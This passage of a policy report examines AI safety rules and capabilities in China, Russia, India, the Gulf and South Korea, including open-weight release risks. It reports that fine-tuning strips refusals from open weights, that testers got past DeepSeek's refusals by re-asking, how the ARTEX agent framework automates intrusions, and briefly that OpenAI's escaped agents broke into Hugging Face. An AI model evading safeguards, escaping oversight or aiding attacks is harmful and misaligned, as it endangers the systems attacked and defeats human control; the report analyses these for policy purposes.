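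The Chinese government's tests mainly cover harmful content, not biological weapons or loss of control. Companies might test for those dangers anyway, and ByteDance, which created a safety department in 2026, might be one that does, but for most models there is no public evidence either way. The lack of published tests is weak evidence that a company skipped them, since a company with good results would have some reason to show them to customers and foreign governments.

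Chinese companies can also fairly object that foreign organisations judge them by foreign standards. Five of the Future of Life Institute's ten information-sharing indicators concern participation in outside initiatives: the Seoul commitments, a G7 reporting scheme, a European Union code of practice, a public statement on superintelligence and the institute's own survey. A company gets no credit on those five for disclosing everything to Chinese regulators.

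The institute tries to limit this bias by briefing its reviewers on Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, leads a safety institute in Beijing. Bias in these indicators can't explain most of the gap. Information sharing was one of the Chinese companies' better areas, and removing it would lower all three companies' average grades. Their worst grades were in risk assessment and existential safety, which cover dangers that China's own AI Safety Governance Framework also lists.

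Private tests can make a model safer, but they do little to reassure a competitor deciding whether it can risk slowing down. OpenAI can't tell from DeepSeek's public statement whether DeepSeek would delay a model that was good at cyberattacks. Chinese regulators could partly reassure competitors without making companies publish sensitive details, for example by confirming which models had passed tests for dangerous capabilities.

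## What happens to a company's safeguards when similar models can be downloaded?

A company controls who uses its model only while it runs the model itself. Once people can download a similar model, an attacker can use that one instead, and the company's safeguards make little difference. A company that withholds a dangerous capability therefore delays public access to that capability by about as long as the best open-weight model takes to catch up.

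### Which safeguards survive a download

A developer that runs its model itself can have a misuse classifier check every request and answer, ban an account that is probing a hospital's network, or repair a weak safeguard for all users at once. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as UK AISI points out. Refusals still come with the weights because the model learns them in training, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which often removes the refusals easily.

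Attackers may not need to do that. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of UK AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped build attacks without any pushback.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Developer applies them to every request | Work only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer can watch and exclude users | Developer can't see private use |
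| Repair or withdrawal | Takes effect for everyone | Old copies stay in use |
| Trained refusals | Users can try to trick the model | Users can also train them away |
| Attack material left out of training | Model is worse at attacks | The same, until someone trains the skill back in |

Size still limits who can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), so many attackers would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could monitor them. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, had found no attacks using Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve.

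### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It decided against a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

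Anthropic then widened access. On 2 June it gave access to about 150 more organisations, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as mostly providers of critical infrastructure. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with most cyber work blocked, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

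In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into a product that scans customers' own code and suggests fixes, without letting them use the model directly (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

Several people predicted when others would catch up. The dates below count from the April announcement, except for Anthropic's forecast, which counts from June.

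| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor | Open-weight models catch up in about six months | October 2026 |
| Andrew Strait of UK AISI | Open models may be five to seven months behind | September–November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Many other companies have similar models in 6 to 12 months | December 2026–June 2027 |
| scaling01 | Chinese models match its general ability on the current trend | March 2027 |

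Stamos spoke to Platformer for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, and Strait's estimate comes from *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Both relied on the usual lag between frontier and open models, but UK AISI warns that its measurements of that lag don't predict when open models will make a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

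The July tests of Kimi K3 support this caution. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks so far, but still well behind the best American models. The delay therefore lasted nearly four months at least. Withholding Mythos Preview may also have lengthened the delay, since Chinese companies can't easily distill a model they can't use.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

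Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 of them (12%) had been fixed. These figures cover all Claude models, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which still had to be checked or reported. A published fix protects only the users who install it.

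In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted the programme's early results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), complaining that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's data. Anthropic had said in May that few had been fixed partly because maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before details become public. That explanation was weaker by November, though many of the reports were newer.

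The shortage of people to check and fix flaws matters more. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. By contrast, companies using another Claude model fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. VulnCheck, a security firm, checked Anthropic's records and found 18 flaws that others had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

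The delay helped well-staffed software companies most. A longer delay would help volunteer projects only if they also got more people to fix flaws. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security groups said organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term as attackers used AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

### Attackers and defenders both use Chinese models

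On 29 October, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American semiconductor and defence organisations, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

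The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, ran a program named ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek's model. ARTEX gives a language model tools to run commands, splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents and keeps a shared record of what they find. A person still directed the attacks in Mandarin (iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*).

AI greatly increased the attackers' speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. CrowdStrike said the attackers had compromised about 140 targets, but its report confirmed further activity inside the networks of only nine, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

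These attacks show that a model well behind the frontier can help skilled hackers do more, but they are weaker evidence about open weights. It isn't clear whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's model or paid to use it on someone else's servers. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have monitored and closed its account. ARTEX also seems able to run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

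Price may matter to attackers as much as weak safeguards do. ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (small pieces of text) in one intrusion. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a simulated attack of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Opus models, and estimated that it would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $1,200 with Opus and $17 with DeepSeek, though the real cost depends on the mix of tokens.

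Open-weight models help defenders too. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion. It had found more tightly restricted American models less useful for this work, according to CNA. Investigators have to examine malicious code and attack records, which safeguards can easily misclassify as an attack. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, so they don't have to send sensitive evidence to an outside provider.

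If strict safeguards on American models block legitimate investigators while attackers use DeepSeek, the attackers gain an advantage. Giving vetted defenders access reduces this problem, but only for organisations that the developer approves in time.

### Chinese companies begin to hold back

In late 2026, several Chinese companies became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

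Ding and Anderson link the changes to the draft export ban on AI attack tools, but Z.ai acted two months before the government published that draft. The companies may also have had their own worries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be strong enough to do real harm.

Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence of a new concern for safety. The company had already kept some of its best models closed in the spring, and ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed this to the need to earn money. The Chinese government has given mixed signals. Commerce Ministry officials have talked to developers about limiting foreign access to advanced models, but in July President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference to encourage open source.

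The changes at Tencent and Moonshot address the main weakness of open-weight safeguards, which is that attackers can remove a model's refusals. Removing them helps an attacker less if the model never learned much about attacks. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving attack material out of training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not perfect. One difficulty is that the companies improved their models' defensive skills at the same time, and finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it.

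### Is this a Chinese problem?

American and European companies also publish model weights. In 2025, Meta released Llama 4, Google released Gemma 3, OpenAI released gpt-oss and France's Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3. Mistral scored lower than every Chinese company in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how carefully it releases a model.

For now, the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says Chinese labs provide practically all of the up-to-date ones. Western companies also build on Chinese models. The American start-up Cursor based one of its coding models partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*.

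If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the best open-weight model would probably fall further behind the best closed models at first. But demand for free, adaptable models would remain, and an American or European company could meet it. Safeguards that depend on Chinese companies withholding their weights would therefore also depend on Western companies doing the same.

### What does one more release add?

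Developers often defend open releases by arguing that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what attackers can already do, rather than by everything an attacker could do with the model. If a similar model can already be downloaded, they argue, withholding another one mainly deprives honest users.

Past attacks give this argument some support. Hackers kept using DeepSeek after the stronger Kimi K3 came out. Others used American models with stronger safeguards. TeamT5 found one group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, and another security firm found hackers using ChatGPT to help decrypt stolen messages. An extra model of similar ability and price would probably have changed little in these cases.

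The objection is that every developer can make the same argument in turn. Suppose that ten developers release models one after another, each 5% more useful to attackers than the last. Each can truthfully say it added only 5%, but the tenth model is about 63% more useful than the one available before the first release (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Developers can also point to each other's planned releases and treat the danger as inevitable, so that none takes responsibility for it.

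Developers could solve part of this problem by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do on a set date. They would then treat a model that crosses a danger threshold as dangerous, however small its improvement over earlier models. The marginal-risk argument would still apply to a developer that releases the fifth model at a given level, since attackers already have four others.

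The argument that releasing an open-weight model adds little risk when similar models already exist is much weaker for the first one to match Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is closed, and Anthropic's vetting and monitoring keep most attackers from using it, so its existence doesn't make the release of an open-weight equivalent harmless.

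## What is Russia building, and under what rules?

Russia has a national AI strategy, two large civilian developers and, since July 2026, its first AI law. The country is short of advanced chips and money, and appears to be far from the frontier. Its developers matter to Western safety rules mainly because they can use and adapt models that others have published, and no Western company's framework covers what Russian developers do with those models.

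### The national strategy

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first AI strategy by decree in October 2019, with goals for 2024 and 2030. CSET (2019), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, found that the strategy had no concrete deadlines, budget or means of enforcement, and that its measures of progress were vague.

Putin revised the strategy in February 2024, with about 40 pages of changes. They list restrictions by "unfriendly countries" as a new challenge, according to the state news agency TASS, and add a definition of "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. But the headline target is for AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles ($136 billion) to the economy by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches new push for domestic AI development*.

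Although that figure is a hoped-for benefit rather than a budget, it is less than a fifth of what Goldman Sachs expected five American technology groups to spend in 2026 alone.

In November 2026, Putin proposed extending the strategy to 2036 and adding a national action plan. In 2017 he had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he now said that even the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, and that Russia should spread AI through the whole economy. This view suits a country that is behind, though China's national plans also emphasise adoption.

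A presidential commission that Putin created in February 2026 will prepare the changes. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, the head of Sber and a former head of Yandex, according to Vedomosti's *Зачем Путин создал комиссию по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The commission has to coordinate policy, set adoption targets and analyse the main risks of AI. An analyst told the newspaper that its purpose was less to develop the technology than to help the state use it, for example in national security. If he is right, some of the people assessing the risks will also be among those most eager to use the technology.

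### Sber and Yandex

Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled, makes the GigaChat models. Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine, makes YandexGPT and the assistant Alice. After its first meeting in May 2026, the commission said the two companies' products were among the best in the world, according to the Kremlin's account. The account gives no test results to support this.

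Independent evidence is much harder to find. The main outside comparisons of frontier models, by Epoch AI and the American and British government institutes, concentrate on American and Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute graded no Russian company in its 2026 safety index. A Russian model that matched the best Chinese ones would probably have attracted more foreign testers, though a missing score doesn't prove that a model is weak.

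Sber and Yandex seem to depend on foreign work to different degrees, based on their own accounts of their models. In November 2025, Sber published the weights of a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and uses about 36 billion of them for each token. Sber said it had trained the model from scratch, though the design resembles that of DeepSeek's V3. Yandex said it had started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and trained them further to make YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in early 2025.

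Both models are at least a year old, and the companies may have changed their methods since. Still, the two cases show why readers can infer little about where a model's abilities come from when it is labelled a "Russian model". A developer that starts from Qwen keeps much of what the model learned in Alibaba's training, and needs far less compute than one that trains a model from scratch.

### Chips, money and people

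Western sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips. There is no reliable public count of Russia's AI chips comparable to ChinaTalk's for China, but world totals give a rough upper limit. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all countries other than the United States and China together account for about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. Russia's share must be a small part of that, because most of the other countries can buy American chips legally.

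*Sovereign Intelligence*, a critical account by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, says industry ratings place Russia eleventh in the world for the density of its data centres. But an ordinary data centre may hold few AI chips or none, so this ranking is a poor guide to how large a model Russia could train.

Investment and staff are also scarce. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) warned that shortages of money, equipment and personnel could cause the strategy to fail. Many specialists left Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers had gone abroad that year, but that most still worked for Russian companies. The figure covers the whole IT industry, so AI researchers may have left at a different rate.

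Putin conceded part of this in his November speech. He said that some countries invest much more in AI, but that Russian specialists are fully competitive and among the most cited in the field, according to RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026). His statement about investment is stronger evidence than his praise of the specialists, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Russia's disadvantage. Even talented researchers can't do much frontier training without chips.

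### The AI law of July 2026

In February 2026, the Russian government was working on a bill to prevent AI risks in sensitive areas such as health care, the courts, public safety and education, according to RIA Novosti's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ внесут в Госдуму* (2026). The bill became Russia's first AI law, but the adopted version covers only large general-purpose models. The law firm Denuo, in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes it as mainly an incentive for developers.

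The government introduced the bill on 25 June, the State Duma (the lower house of parliament) passed it on 8 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July.

Federal Law 243-FZ applies to models that have at least 1 billion parameters and can do many intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The size threshold is very low. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters, and some models above the threshold run on a phone. The threshold therefore can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and it doesn't seem meant to.

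The law's main purpose is to define which models count as Russian. It creates two categories:

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Entirely by a Russian company | Largely by a Russian company |
| Foreign open-source components | No | Yes |
| Data processing and storage | In Russia | In Russia |
| Compliance with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values" | Yes | Yes |

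Developers of approved models get priority for state support and access to government data. The government can also reserve whole sectors for these models. A company that is already using another model in such a sector on 1 March 2027 can keep using it until September 2032 if the data stays in Russia, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

Other parts of the law are weaker than in early drafts. According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), the government dropped mandatory labelling of AI-generated content, so developers and large websites only have to let users add a label. Companies can be liable for breaking the law, but the authorities had set no penalties by August.

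### How a model becomes Russian

On 27 November 2026, the digital ministry published draft rules for awarding the two labels, most of which would take effect in March 2027. Interfax's *Разработаны правила развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the procedure. A laboratory at the Russian Academy of Sciences first checks whether the model complies with the law and fits the Russian "cultural context". The ministry then reviews the documents and asks the security agencies to approve the application. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry adds approved models to a register that it plans to make public.

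For national models, the ministry also proposes that the developer must control the model's essential characteristics and be able to train it further without restriction, even if this changes what the model can do.

This condition would in practice rule out closed foreign models served from abroad, and it suits downloaded open-weight models much better. The ministry presumably wants to prevent a foreign company from switching off a Russian service, which Putin described in his speech as someone pressing a "button". But a developer that is free to train a model further can also remove its refusals.

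Critics of the law worry more about its political use. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center, in an article whose subtitle calls Russian AI a weapon of propaganda, argues that Moscow wants to preserve its influence over information in the former Soviet countries. The source is partisan, but Putin's reasoning gives its argument some support. He told the conference that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users.

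### Are there any rules for severe risks?

Severe risks get little attention in the published rules. At the bill's first reading, the Communist deputy Irina Filatova pointed out that it mentioned the safety of people, society and the state only in very general terms. A ministry official replied that work on safety was under way and promised first results by autumn, according to Kommersant's *ИИ в законе* (2026).

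The ministry says the November package will make AI services safer. But Interfax describes checks on legal compliance, culture and control by the developer, with no test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The security agencies could run such tests in private before approving a model, but outsiders could not know what the agencies looked for or whether a poor result would stop a release.

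Russia's older measures do even less about catastrophic risks. Russian companies and research organisations adopted a voluntary AI ethics code in 2021, and both Sber and Yandex signed it. The code sets out general principles, such as respect for human rights and human responsibility for what AI systems do, but no capability thresholds. Under a 2020 law, the government can also set up experimental legal regimes, which suspend certain rules so that companies can test new technology, such as driverless vehicles, within set limits. These regimes were not designed to hold back a dangerous model.

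Russian companies also have not signed the Seoul commitments. Sber or Yandex may have internal rules for dangerous models, but neither is known to have published a frontier safety framework.

In November, Putin called for limits on what AI agents may do without human control and involvement, and for insurance against the errors of such systems, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*. The proposed limits resemble current work in China. He also told officials to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted cyberattacks, after a sharp rise in October. But he warned against excessive bans, and his remarks included no date or threshold for the limits on agents.

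### A gap that depends on other countries' models

Russia is a clear gap in coverage. This would be most dangerous if Sber or Yandex could train a frontier model, which looks unlikely while sanctions hold and American companies keep increasing their spending. A small developer could still make a technical breakthrough, but it would need a great deal of compute to use it.

The more immediate concern is that Russian developers can get better models without a breakthrough. Each new open-weight release gives them a stronger starting point within days. They pay only to adapt and run it, and Russian law offers rewards for doing this in Russia. The best model available there therefore depends heavily on what Chinese and Western companies decide to publish.

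Russian companies' reliance on foreign models gives foreign developers some influence over Russian capabilities, though not over Russian conduct. If Alibaba and others keep their best models closed, Russian companies will have to use older open models or train more from scratch.

Closed models offer only partial protection. Putin complained in November about the "shadow" use of AI at work, including foreign models, which suggests that Russians still use services their government would rather they avoided. Account checks can catch some of these users. Stolen weights would be a more serious problem, because even if Russia has too few chips to train a frontier model, it may still have enough to run one. Western companies therefore can't relax the security of their weights just because Russian models are behind.

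## What are India, the Gulf states and South Korea building, and under what rules?

India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea all fund their own AI models, but none is close to the frontier. Unlike Russia, these four countries can legally buy American chips and use American models. This gives American suppliers, and above all the American government, some influence over them.

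### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), 44% of the budget goes to computing power and 19% to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. "Safe & Trusted AI" gets 0.2%, or about $2.4 million.

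India's government has spent much less than it planned. It spent 19 crore rupees in the first financial year, cut the next year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore, and set aside 1,000 crore (about $116 million) for the current year.

Most of the Mission's chips belong to private companies. Fifteen approved providers rent them out, and the state pays part of the bill, so users pay about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour for each chip. The pool grew from 38,000 chips in December 2025 to more than 45,000 by June 2026, and the government wants 100,000. The usual subsidy is 40%, but developers of foundation models get their computing power free, according to a person familiar with the scheme cited in Outlook Business's *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

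Much of this capacity seems to be idle. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in October 2026 that nearly 80% of the chips were unused. By July, the government had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, which 45,000 chips could deliver in about nine days. That total may leave out the foundation-model developers, who need far more.

The Mission also spreads its support widely. Of the first 190 projects, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Business Standard that India should concentrate its subsidised chips on a few strong developers, because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately at the frontier.

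### How good are Indian models?

The government has selected 20 proposals for foundation models, of which 12 are for large models and eight for small ones. The best-known developer is Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up. The government was preparing to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for computing power, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. BharatGen, a non-profit consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received a grant of about $120 million, the largest under the Mission.

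| Developer | Model | Parameters | Artificial Analysis index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | 18 |
| Sarvam | Sarvam 30B | About 30 billion | 12 |
| BharatGen | Param-2 | 17 billion | No score found |
| Soket AI | EKA-1 | 26 billion | No score found |
| ZenteiQ | Dhīr 2B and 5B | About 2 and 5 billion | No score found |

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) notes that Sarvam trained both models from scratch in India and published the weights. They improved on the company's previous model, which was based on one from France's Mistral AI and scored 8 on Artificial Analysis' index. But they scored far below the best Chinese model's 47 in late November, even allowing for changes to the index since April.

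Indian training runs are much smaller than the largest Chinese ones. Soket trained EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model that the Indian government unveiled in November 2026, on 7.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token, that took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. The largest Chinese runs have used about 17 times as many. The figure for EKA-1 could be lower if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

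India ranks third in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy report. That ranking measures the strength of a country's whole AI sector, so India can do well without a frontier model. Its companies could also make useful products without one. EKA-1 can run on computers with no internet connection, and BharatGen builds speech tools for Indian languages. BharatGen eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter model, but it had received only 1,400 chips, its founding director said in Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. Sarvam trained its models on more than 4,096 H100 chips, according to Nvidia.

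### Dependence on American companies

Even models that the government calls indigenous depend on American technology. Sarvam used Nvidia chips, and ZenteiQ trained the Dhīr models on Google chips. Rhodium found that most business computing from India runs abroad on global cloud services, and that foreign AI products dominate the Indian market.

American AI companies also depend on India. It is Anthropic's second-largest market, and OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' (TCS) data-centre business, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). TCS agreed to buy 50,000 Claude licences for its staff.

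On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to switch the models off for every customer, and that the government seemed worried about a way of bypassing safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two and a half weeks later, after the government lifted the restrictions.

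Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few Indian companies can have relied on it yet. The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more, because India had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, only weeks before. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes the head of an Indian security firm, who said that companies would have to return to older tools and manual reviews, so that fixing flaws would take weeks instead of hours. He sells security services, and his estimate is hard to check, but the order did cut off defenders along with potential attackers.

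The order strengthened the case for Indian models. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that anyone whose most important technology has "external control loops" must accept being vulnerable, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. But experts in the same article estimated that an Indian model as good as Fable would cost tens of billions of dollars. Downloading a foreign open-weight model is much cheaper. In November, Sarvam announced a service that runs such models, including several Chinese ones, for customers (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*). Sarvam, rather than the models' Chinese developers, would have to add misuse classifiers and watch for suspicious accounts.

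### India's rules

India has no AI law. The main policy document is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a committee appointed by the IT ministry published in November 2025. The committee concluded that existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime could deal with many of the risks, and that India should generally regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal.

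The guidelines do cover severe risks. Their six categories of risk include loss of control and national security, which covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For loss of control, the committee recommends human approval at critical decision points, with automatic cut-offs where machines act too fast for a person to intervene. It also wants a national database where companies can report AI incidents without fear of penalties.

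Most of the measures in the guidelines are voluntary, although the committee said regulators might later make some mandatory. The guidelines set no capability threshold at which a developer should withhold a model. An Indian bank that uses AI must still follow the central bank's rules, but a developer has no duty to check whether its model could help someone attack that bank.

India set up an AI Safety Institute in 2025 that is supposed to fill part of the gap. Its tasks are to conduct research, draft standards, develop tests and advise regulators, according to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office. The institute works through universities and other partners, and much of the research under the Mission's safety programme has concerned bias, privacy and deepfakes. The institute does not appear to have published any test of a frontier model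 for cyberattack or biological-weapons capabilities. The safety budget is so small that the institute would struggle to run such tests regularly.

### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that produced the Seoul commitments. The United States, China, 84 other countries and two international organisations endorsed its New Delhi Declaration. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later put the total at 91. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains no concrete commitments.

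Companies made two voluntary promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They will publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity, and they will test their models better in under-represented languages and cultures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed, as did Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to the consultancy The Asia Group.

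This was the first time Indian developers had joined Western ones in a set of frontier AI commitments, but the commitments don't cover dangerous capabilities. The language tests could still help with safety, since a model's refusals may be weaker in languages that made up little of its training data. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that people had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that neither topic had made it into the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

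### Should access come before frontier risk?

The Indian government gives three main reasons for putting access first. India has no frontier developer, so strict rules for frontier models would burden Indian companies without removing much danger. The benefits are also large and near-term, such as better diagnosis in rural clinics or advice by phone for farmers who can't read but can speak to it in their own language. And the harms Indians already experience, including deepfakes and discrimination, differ from those that worry researchers in San Francisco. The committee therefore wants risk assessments to be based on evidence of harm in India.

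Another worry is that safety rules can keep other countries dependent if the United States and China also decide who may use the best models. The two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. The June order made this worry much more credible.

Critics can still object that India is exposed wherever a model comes from, since an attacker can use a Chinese or American model against an Indian hospital. Evidence of past harm is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because the first case could be the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent. India's digital identity and payment systems serve hundreds of millions of people, so a successful attack on them could do exceptional damage.

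The government's argument is a convincing reason not to apply Western frontier rules to companies like Soket, but a much weaker reason to neglect testing the foreign models that Indians use. Testing need not delay access, and India could make test results or early access a condition of large public contracts with American companies. If the best defensive tools are frontier models, the goals of access and frontier safety partly overlap.

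### The Gulf: chips with conditions

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and they want others to train and run AI there. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building the first part for OpenAI and other American companies.

These plans depend on American export licences. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each allowance was nearly as large as the IndiaAI Mission's entire pool of chips at the time, and the chips were newer and more powerful. The department required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its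 systems as part of a 2024 deal with Microsoft.

The known conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and technology away from China. They don't seem to require a Gulf developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The United States could add such a requirement to future licences, and this may be the strongest tool any outside government has for influencing a non-Western developer's safety practices.

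Emirati developers also publish open-weight models. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, released Falcon 180B, then among the strongest open models. In 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The United States can therefore use licences to control the chips in Abu Dhabi more effectively than the origin of the models that run on them.

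G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute both signed the Seoul commitments, but only G42 has published a full safety framework. That framework sets thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, and requires G42 to pause development of a model it can't secure well enough. No Saudi company signed in Seoul, and Humain, which makes the Arabic model ALLaM, has no widely known published frontier framework.

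### South Korea: a law and a competition

South Korea has gone further than India or the Gulf states in writing safety duties into law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for handling safety incidents. The law also covers foreign companies whose services affect people in South Korea, so it can apply to OpenAI or Anthropic as well as Naver, the country's main search company.

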